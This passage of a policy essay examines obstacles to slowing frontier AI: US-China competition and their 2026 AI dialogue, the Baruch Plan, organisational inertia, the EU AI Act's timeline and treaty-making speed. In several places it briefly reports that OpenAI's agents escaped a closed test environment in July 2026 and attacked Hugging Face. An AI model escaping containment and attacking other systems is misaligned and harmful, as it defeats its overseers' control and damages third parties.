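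We can't tell from such statements how much of the race the rhetoric caused. Politicians also talk about races because races exist, and companies would compete for customers even if no president ever mentioned China. The rhetoric didn't prevent talks either, since Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in the same remarks where he spoke of winning. It probably affects what a leader can concede more than whether he will meet his rival.

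### Is China in the same race?

Much depends on whether China is trying to build superintelligence first. Chatham House describes AGI or superintelligence as the main goal of the competition between China and the United States. It cites an expected $98 billion of Chinese AI investment in 2025 and a reported $110 billion of private investment in the United States. The two figures may not cover the same things, and neither shows what the money was for. One country could spend as much on factory robots and hospital software as another spends on training frontier models.

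Official Chinese plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption and no date for AGI. The plan called for intelligent devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese state was racing towards superintelligence.

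Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's aim is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The Chinese government could decide to back these companies at any time, and outsiders might not know immediately.

China's low demand for American chips may mean that it is not rushing to develop AI, since a government desperate to move fast would presumably want every good chip it could get. Alternatively, China may expect a long contest and want to be free of American suppliers before the next restriction. Bessent believes China's chip industry is probably many years behind, although he has reason to make American policy look successful.

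In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He risks little by proposing this, because the country that is behind gains most from sharing. The proposal could reflect a sincere wish for safety, a wish for better chips, or both.

China is clearly competing in AI and wants to be independent of the United States, but there is only weak evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. This improves the prospects for a treaty limited to superintelligence, because Beijing might be giving up something it was not urgently seeking. It does less to reassure the American side, because if Chinese models are as close behind as Amodei estimates, American companies will feel pressure to stay ahead whether or not anyone in Beijing intends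 to overtake them.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up its nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this offer and the debate around it from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. The scientists and officials who had drafted an earlier version thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could turn civilian plants to military use. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

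Baruch added that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of an offender. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

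The order of the steps mattered because each proposal left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory and uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it knew whether any controls would work. The Soviet Union also feared being exposed without a veto, since it expected to be outvoted in any body with a Western majority.

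A better sequence might not have been enough to secure international control of the bomb. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme after Hiroshima and showed little sign that he would stop it. The American commitment to international control was also uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans for such control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support may be tenuous or cynical. They also found that secrecy probably did harm, and that governments mostly improvised instead of following a grand strategy.

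The parallel with AI is close in some respects. Civilian and military uses overlap, as they did with uranium. The leading state would want controls in place before it gave anything up, while the state behind it would want the leader to give up its advantage first. Both would have to let foreigners inspect what they most want to hide.

Other differences make an agreement on superintelligence easier. Nobody has built one, so neither side would have to give up a weapon it already owns or trust the other to destroy one. A superintelligence might also threaten the government that owned it, unlike an atomic bomb in storage, so Chinese and American leaders might have good reason to fear their own AI.

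But control is harder now in some ways. In 1946 governments ran the bomb programmes, while today private companies build most frontier models and earn money from each improvement. Uranium has to be mined and can't be copied, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them easily, so control would have to rest on chips and data centres. The 1946 case still shows how suspicion can wreck a plan that most governments support, but it is a poor guide to the odds of success today because of these differences and because it is only one failure.

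### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of November, officials had described six further understandings, but only the first two in this table appear in both governments' written lists of results.

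| Month | Understanding | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| September | Joint work to prevent misuse of AI | China's foreign minister |
| November | Exchange of methods for testing advanced models | Bessent, in a speech, as an expectation |
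| November | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent, on television |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters |

The Chinese and American lists both promise only an exchange of views. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the dialogue and the channel in three sentences. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its wording, which is nearly the same as the Chinese but calls the subject "super intelligence".

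Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations. They held a first session in September and agreed to another before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This is close to Leicht's expectation that the United States would make bilateral deals but no general treaty.

The incident channel could ease the security dilemma. If an AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an early call from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

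The remaining items are vaguer or rest on one side's account. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump did not specify the guardrails' content, date or method. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though he would not accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

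Bessent's report on military decisions, the most specific of the November claims, is also poorly documented. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved and AI should not act on its own in major military operations. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included this. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions.

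Presidents Trump and Xi could have put in writing their agreement that humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions. On the same day, they and President Putin endorsed a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. In November 2024, the US and Chinese governments' written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden had included a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

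Even if the new understanding were written down, it would leave much open, because nobody has said what counts as a major operation or how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

None of the six understandings limits how fast either country develops AI. A government could keep a human in charge of every missile, answer every call on the incident channel and still train larger models as quickly as its companies can build data centres. American officials evidently want to keep it that way. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned in September that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. When CNBC asked Bessent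 how the military understanding fitted with winning the AI race, he said it had nothing to do with competition.

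## Organisational habit in AI companies and governments

Any government that wanted to slow AI would have to work through its existing departments, and the companies would have to comply using staff, contracts and data centres they had assembled to build more capable models. Organisations often respond to a new problem with a familiar procedure, as the American and Chinese governments did when they fitted their AI dialogue into existing trade talks. This habit can keep organisations working as before even when their leaders want to change direction.

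### How routines form and why they last

A routine is a way of doing a task that people follow without working it out again each time. Levitt and March (1988) argue that behaviour in organisations is based on routines, and that people act more on what seems appropriate or legitimate than by calculating consequences.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that an organisation stores much of its knowledge in routines and keeps it by using them. Much of an AI company's skill at training models lies in what its engineers do when a run fails, which a manual can only partly capture. If the company trained nothing for two years, it would lose some of that skill. Nelson and Winter also described routine as a truce over who does what and who gets which resources. Moving half of a company's computers from training to safety research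 would upset that truce, and the training team might fight the move even if its members thought the company did too little safety work.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) why organisations with fixed routines are so common. Customers, investors and staff favour organisations that reliably deliver what they promised on time and can account for how they spent money and reached decisions. Each requires an organisation to work in much the same way from day to day, so it formalises its goals and standardises its work. People then come to benefit from keeping things as they are. Organisations without stable routines fail more often, so the survivors are the ones that find change hardest.

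Hannan and Freeman applied this mainly to an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and types of customer. They expected changes to the core to be rare and to raise the risk of failure, because such changes interrupt reliable work. They expected changes at the edges, such as buying a similar firm, to do little harm. They also expected inertia to grow with age and size.

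By their definition, an organisation has high inertia if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. An AI company that reorganises its management every six months could still be inert. If AI begins to advance twice as fast, as METR estimated had happened at Anthropic, a ministry that keeps adapting at its old speed becomes more inert.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later derived the selection argument formally, showing that median inertia rises over time in a closed population of organisations. The effect is stronger when a change in one unit forces changes in many others, and when leaders cannot foresee those changes. Frontier AI is not a closed population, since new companies can still enter with different habits.

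### Does changing course endanger an organisation?

Records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years support part of the theory. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose immediately, but the extra risk then declined.

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, tested the theory on Silicon Valley technology firms that were at most ten years old when they entered the sample. Interviewers asked each firm's founder about its original model of organisation, meaning how it chose staff, kept them and controlled their work, and asked the current chief executive about its present model. The researchers then followed 154 firms until June 2001 to see which failed. Firms that had changed the founder's model were more likely to fail, but hiring an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference to failure. Among the 42 firms that went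 public after entering the sample, both changes slowed the growth of market value.

On this account, an organisation's survival depends more on what its staff expect of it than on who runs it. A developer might lose many of its researchers if it turned to restraint when they had joined to build the most capable models, or if it abandoned the safety work they had joined for. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing would probably not see a slower pace as a betrayal.

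Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, found a different result for American airlines between 1962 and 1985, a period that includes the deregulation of 1978. Airlines that had changed strategy more often were no more likely to fail, and the upheaval in the industry did not make airlines more likely to change strategy. Kelly and Amburgey count the second result against the theory because they had taken it to predict more change. However, companies that carry on as before while their industry is transformed are inert in the ordinary sense.

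Such conflicts may come from the method. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, point out that successful firms tend to expand and failing firms tend to replace their leaders, so researchers who simply compare firms that changed with firms that did not will attribute existing differences to the change. They can solve this for an outcome such as growth by comparing each firm before and after the change, but not for survival, because a firm fails only once. One could therefore object that the Silicon Valley firms that redesigned themselves were already in trouble. But firms in trouble also tend to replace their chief executives, and that change did not noticeably raise the failure rate.

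None of this research concerns a company that slowed its main work for the public's safety. The research suggests that a frontier developer's managers would have some reason to fear a change of goals even if their rivals made the same change, but it does not show how large the risk would be.

### Momentum in AI companies

Inertia keeps development going at a frontier developer because the company's routine is to train more capable models, usually with more computing power. It hires people who are good at this and rents data centres years ahead.

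Organisations that have made one kind of change often seem more likely to make it again, as the Finnish newspapers were at first. Researchers call this momentum and usually explain it by the skill and confidence people gain with practice. Beck and colleagues doubt this explanation. Suppose that four firms have fixed yearly chances of reorganising of 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and that over some years they reorganise 0, 1, 2 and 3 times. The average chance is 15 percent for all four firms, 20 percent for those that have reorganised at least once, 25 percent for those that have done so at least twice and 30 percent for the one that has done so three times. Reorganising appears to make further reorganising more likely, although no firm's chance has changed. Similarly, years of scaling may have made AI companies keener to scale, or the companies that were always keenest may be the ones that reached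 the frontier.

Contracts and investment plans are a more tangible source of momentum. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. He expected annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of that year and hundreds of billions by 2030. These were unaudited statements and targets. Spread evenly, the commitments would be $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the annualised revenue he expected at the end of 2025. A company in that position can pay its suppliers only if it grows very fast or investors believe it will.

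Whether a company shows inertia by continuing with a planned training run depends on why it continues. Suppose it must pay $10 billion for a year's computing whether or not it uses the computers, and now expects its next model to earn only $6 billion. It would lose $10 billion by leaving the computers idle but only $4 billion by training the model, so training is the rational choice. If the supplier offered to release it from the contract for $3 billion, cancelling would be cheaper, and a company that still trained the model because the run was in its plan would be showing inertia.

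If the company could instead earn $5 billion by using the computers to run its existing models for customers, postponing the new model would cost only $1 billion. Expected losses of $2 billion from accidents with the new model would then justify the delay. A contract for computing power therefore puts more pressure on a company to earn revenue than to train new models. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining fits this, because the company kept selling and releasing products throughout. A company with such a contract would find it far harder to halt all work on frontier models, including their sale.

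Resistance can also come from people who know what they would lose. In *The Limits of Organizational Change*, Herbert Kaufman describes people who resist change to protect their existing advantages, and others who fear for the quality of the work or resent what the change would demand of them. A research director who opposes a pause because her bonus depends on the next model is acting on an incentive, but to an outsider she looks much like a colleague who has never considered doing anything else.

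Habit and calculated self-interest need different remedies. Compensation or a penalty can sway someone who is weighing gains and losses. Habit responds better to time, training and new instructions, and it could keep a company racing for a while after the payoffs favoured pacing. Changing the incentives and watching how fast behaviour follows can distinguish the two. The 2026 pauses come closest to such a test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted risky training within weeks of discovering what their agents had done, so their routines did not prevent a quick stop. This suggests that expected losses and competition are the main obstacles to a longer slowdown, but the evidence is limited because a pause of a few weeks disturbs few careers or contracts.

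### Standard procedures in government

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) compares three models of how governments act, using the confrontation of October 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first treats a state as one person with one purpose, as diplomats often do. In the second, a government's actions are the output of large organisations that each follow standard procedures, and leaders can mostly choose only among things those organisations already know how to do. In the third, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials.

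LibreTexts' *Model II The Organizational Process Model* illustrates the second model with the usual example of Soviet crews who failed to conceal the missile sites because they built them the way they did at home. A single rational actor that had secretly shipped missiles across an ocean would have hidden them on arrival.

Allison found a similar pattern in Washington. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that photographed the missiles did not take place until 14 October. The Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent part of those ten days arguing over whose pilot should fly, and Air Force pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. Bad weather also contributed to the delay, so it is unclear exactly how much of it the dispute caused.

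Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Standard procedures enable a government as well as constrain it, because they let it do things it could not improvise, such as keeping a fleet at sea. They constrain it most when a task falls between organisations or belongs to none of them, as inspecting another country's AI data centres would.

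The budget cycle is one cause of delay. US federal departments begin preparing a budget about eighteen months before the financial year it covers, which starts on 1 October. A department that learned in December 2026 that it had to inspect data centres would be late for the budget beginning in October 2027 and might have to wait another year. It could divert money from other work or ask Congress for more. But when Congress just extends the previous year's budget, as it often does, departments generally cannot start new programmes.

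The division of work between departments could slow negotiation. In the United States, the Treasury leads the AI talks with China, the Commerce Department controls chip exports and the State Department has most of the experience with arms treaties. Each has to agree a position with the others before it can offer anything to Beijing, and China's ministries have to do the same. Separate departments can also send unintended signals. Someone who sees the United States as a single actor would read the chip rules issued just before the November summit as a bargaining move. On Allison's second model, Commerce may just have finished its rules that week. If officials in Beijing can't tell which explanation is right, they may well assume it was a bargaining move.

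Technical staff would be the scarcest resource for inspection. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay many researchers several times that. A new inspector may also wait months for a security clearance. Inspecting every large developer in two countries would take many times the six METR employees whom Anthropic let in. Governments would also hire from the same small group of people as the companies they inspect.

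In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies decide in advance which model capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter controls or a suspension. Officials' habit of following procedure would then help, because they would not need to work out a position after the event. The proposal draws on existing reports and research, and Xavier has not tested it. Two governments would also have to agree on the triggers, which could take as long as agreeing on the response.

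### How much a crisis can change

The missile crisis is also evidence that governments can act quickly. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, assembled a small group outside the usual government channels and announced a naval blockade six days later. By the following June, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement to set up a direct communications line between their capitals.

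Governments have moved quickly on AI too. In April 2023 Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. It recruited researchers from universities and companies, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. This shows that a government can get around its pay scales and hiring rules for one small body that a prime minister cares about. But an inspectorate with powers to enter company premises would also need legislation.

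A crisis can loosen one kind of inertia while hardening another. In *Unbundling The Structure of Inertia*, Clark Gilbert studied how newspapers responded to digital media and distinguished between failing to change what an organisation spends money on and failing to change how it works. A strong sense of threat helped the newspapers shift their spending, but it also narrowed the responses they considered, which made their routines more rigid. If governments behave similarly, an AI disaster could lead them to set up a well-funded inspectorate within months, whose staff would then inspect data centres much as they had once inspected power stations.

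### When habit protects safety

Once people perform a safety procedure regularly, inertia helps to preserve it. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982, with very demanding rules for training and inspection. Those rules stayed in force after he left, and the navy says that it has never had a reactor accident. Along with habit, an executive order of 1982 protected the routines from later leaders in a hurry by giving Rickover's successors eight-year terms and keeping the programme's authority in one place.

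Founders' intentions are less durable without such support. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that an organisation's strategic orientation often changes after its founders leave, partly because of where their successors come from. But Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause while its founders were still in charge. Nelson and Winter's account suggests that this was easy because nobody had ever carried out such a pause, so dropping it disrupted no one's work. By contrast, the company tests its models before each release, so many employees know how to do it and expect to do it again.

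A safety habit can also outlast its usefulness. The closed environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July was a safety measure. If a company keeps using a test because earlier models passed through it without trouble, it gets reassurance that the newer models no longer justify. For this reason, Xavier recommends reviewing controls every three or six months.

An agreement to limit AI would be easier to keep if inspectors and companies had worked together for some time before the limits took effect. They would have settled who may enter which building, what the inspectors may copy and who hears about a problem first. Breaking the agreement would then mean stopping work that many people did every week.

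## How long laws, treaties and joint projects take

Inspectors and companies can't get used to working with each other until a law or treaty brings them together, and agreeing on one can take years. The European Union took more than three years to adopt its AI Act, and some of the Act's requirements will not apply until 2028. But governments sometimes move quickly, as in 1963, when three nuclear powers agreed on the text of a test ban in ten days after failing to agree on one for years.

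### Why rules are hard to make and hard to change

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained much of this delay in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before existing policy can change. For an American law, these are the House of Representatives, the Senate and usually the President. Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart.

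Suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured from 0 to 10 and is now 2, and each government prefers rules closer to its ideal. A government whose ideal is 6 would accept anything between 2 and 10, and one whose ideal is 3 would accept only rules between 2 and 4. If both must agree, the new rules will fall between 2 and 4. Also requiring a third government's agreement makes no difference if its ideal is 5, because it would accept anything in that range. But if its ideal is 1, it will block any tightening, however many other governments want it.

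Laws are also hard to repeal, because the same veto players who had to agree to pass them must agree to remove them. Paul Pierson described another reason why policies last in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Early choices become harder to reverse as people adapt to them, which is called path dependence. Pierson illustrated this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black, but if the first three balls are red, the chance that the fourth is red is four in five.

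People invest in skills, contracts and organisations that suit the existing rules, and those who benefit gain the means to defend them. Pierson thought this happens more in politics than in markets, partly because competition does not drive out bad laws. If AI companies go several more years without a limit on their pace, more investors, suppliers and armies will plan around fast progress, and a limit will hurt more of them. An early agreement could also become hard to reverse, even if its negotiators had misjudged the danger.

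This makes the timing of rules difficult, as David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply correct later, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this dilemma.

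Frontier AI is still fairly early on this scale in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Governments also know more about the dangers than they did before the incidents of July 2026. They do not know where a safe limit lies, which is a reason to choose a limit they can change later.

### The EU's AI Act

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the European Commission. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each settle a position on it and then negotiate a common text. The dates below come mostly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

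| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament settles its position |
| 9 December 2023 | The two agree on a text after three days of talks |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
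| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products |

Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use for recruitment and banks use to judge creditworthiness, will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will begin after more than seven years. Negotiators took about 32 months to agree on the text, and the first high-risk duties will begin 48 months after that, so most of the time will have gone on preparing to apply the law.

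The duties for stand-alone systems under the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national systems for supervising and certifying AI. A company that follows an official standard can presume that its system complies with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and wanted them by 30 April 2025, according to a European Parliament (2025) briefing.

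The postponement took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, although it needed the consent of the same institutions as the original Act. One explanation is that if they had not agreed by 2 August 2026, companies would have faced the duties without the standards that explained how to meet them. In Tsebelis's terms, a worse status quo left more room for agreement. A postponement is also much simpler to draft than a new law, and industry was pressing for lighter rules.

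The Act shows some path dependence too. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, much as a product-safety law would. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because people can use them for almost anything. After the Council and Parliament took up the problem, lawmakers kept the original scheme and added separate rules for these models.

The rules for general-purpose models matter most for transformative AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that lawmakers did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers must document their models, and those with the largest models must also manage the risks to society. But the Act does not limit how fast providers may develop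 new models, so it would not have given Europe a common pace even if every part had applied on time.

In one way, the Act was easier to pass than a treaty between the United States and China would be. No single country could block the Act, because national governments can outvote one another in the Council on laws of this kind. Either the US or China could veto a treaty, and the US Senate would also have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement instead, but a later president can usually abandon one more easily than a treaty.

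### A fast treaty and a slow one

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on ending nuclear tests in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Instruments of the time often could not distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for at least seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

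In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped trying to ban underground nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covers only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text on 25 July. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took far longer. The UN General Assembly called for one in December 1961, the United States presented a draft in August 1965, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. Its terms barred most members from having nuclear weapons and required them to accept inspections, but let five countries keep their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether American allies in Europe could share control of American bombs. Other states then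 bargained for access to civilian nuclear technology and for a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

The test ban went quickly because only three governments had to agree on its text, none of them had to admit inspectors, and all three could continue testing underground. They tested underground at a high rate, and France and China refused to join. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

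An AI agreement could also be reached faster if it covered only what governments can check from outside and don't mind giving up. An agreement to warn each other about accidents would meet both conditions. A ban on the largest data centres might meet the first, because they are hard to hide, but companies and governments would strongly object. A limit on what researchers may do with an existing data centre would be harder to check, as the underground tests were, because a rival might need to go inside.

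### How far AI could move during a negotiation

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gave that figure, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months using an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent.

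If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year negotiation and becomes 64 times as long. If a model could do a 16-hour task when talks began, its successor could do a 1,024-hour task by the end, which is about half a year of full-time work. The table gives the same calculation for other doubling times and for two real negotiations. One is the nine-month negotiation of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

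| Doubling time | Nine months (Montreal Protocol) | Two years | 32 months (text of the AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8 times | 300 times | 2,000 times |
| Four months | 5 times | 64 times | 256 times |
| Seven months | 2 times | 11 times | 24 times |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. For a two-year negotiation, the result ranges from 11 to 300 depending only on the doubling time chosen. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it could not confirm most of the growth in the example even if it happened. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, so a model that can work on them for 64 times as long would not necessarily have 64 times the effect on the economy.

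Even at the slowest rate in the table, the technology would change so much during negotiations that a limit based on what models could do at the start might be far too low or aimed at the wrong danger by the end. The Montreal Protocol handles a milder form of this problem by letting members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. States could similarly agree on a procedure for setting AI limits and let a technical body choose the numbers, though each state would have to trust that body.

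Governments could also halt AI development while they negotiate. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958, soon after their talks began. This gave diplomats nearly three years, but they hadn't agreed on a treaty when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

### Could a crisis break the deadlock?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge agreement between the leading powers nearly impossible at present but argue that a disaster could change this. They reason that a sudden and visible failure makes it harder for governments to do nothing, briefly concentrates authority in a few hands and weakens opponents' ability to block action. An AI crisis might begin with a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system. The researchers do not want a crisis,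 but they expect governments to write rules after one and want them to prepare good ones beforehand.

They base their conditions for success on three cases. The 2008 financial crisis led to new rules and institutions because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood the cause, suitable institutions already existed, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to act quickly. After the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, Britain reformed how it handles such emergencies, but little changed internationally. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts and still produced no strong international system, because governments disputed its origin, blamed each other and had given the World Health Organization no enforcement powers.

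These three cases make it plausible that preparation helps, but they cannot show which of the four conditions are necessary, especially since the successful case had all of them.

The Chernobyl disaster, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention more briefly, partly supports their argument. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two conventions, one requiring states to notify others of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other afterwards. These duties demanded little of governments, and diplomats could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published on both subjects. A convention on the safety of the power stations themselves, which affected how governments ran their reactors, entered into force only in 1996, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

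Chernobyl also casts doubt on the condition that a crisis must hurt all the major powers. The fallout harmed the Soviet Union and parts of Europe far more than the United States, yet all of them accepted the first two conventions. Equal harm may be necessary only when the new duties are burdensome.

The reforms after 2008 were larger but also took years. Leaders of the G20 major economies met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, and set up the Financial Stability Board the following April. Regulators agreed stricter international rules on banks' capital, Basel III, in December 2010 and gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full. At the rates in the table above, even two years could be too long to wait for the first AI rules.

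The AI incidents of 2026 were a small test of the argument. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, companies had paused some training and signed the White House accord, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. But by December there were still no new laws. As after Chernobyl, governments and companies first accepted measures that required little sacrifice. We can't attribute all of this to the incidents, though, because Trump and Xi had already agreed on AI talks in May.

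Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the attack was not a crisis in their sense. It killed nobody and directly harmed few companies, and no public body had clear authority to respond. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their argument hard to disprove, because any incident that changed little can be dismissed as too small. A larger disaster might also leave no recovery period in which to negotiate, for example if people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system.

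Governments can also write bad rules when they hurry. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later relied on it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. After an AI disaster, a frightened legislature might give the government wide powers over computing that the government would be slow to give up.

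Companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. They hold most of the information about how their models fail, so officials in an emergency would depend on them. Lobbying is already heavy in normal times. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025, and that France and Germany weakened the AI Act's rules on the most general models for fear of losing competitiveness. Countries left out of the negotiations may have no say in the rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, poorer countries had to live with financial rules that richer ones had largely written.

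For these reasons Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties before a crisis and agreeing on which events would trigger them. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals. Governments agreed to it years after an American-led draft was ready. They also want public AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers. This preparation would save drafting time and give officials something to compare with the companies' proposals. But governments would still have to accept the burdens the rules impose, which a good draft does not reduce.

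### Would a joint project be slower?

Governments might instead build advanced AI together. Large scientific projects have a mixed record on speed, so an international project would not necessarily be slow.

In June 1950 the physicist Isidor Rabi proposed at a UNESCO meeting that European countries set up a joint laboratory. The convention founding CERN, now Europe's main laboratory for particle physics, entered into force in 1954. In November 1959 its large new accelerator reached full energy, about eight months before a similar American machine at Brookhaven. The joint project was therefore no slower than the national one, although it benefited from an idea for focusing the beam that Brookhaven's physicists had shared.

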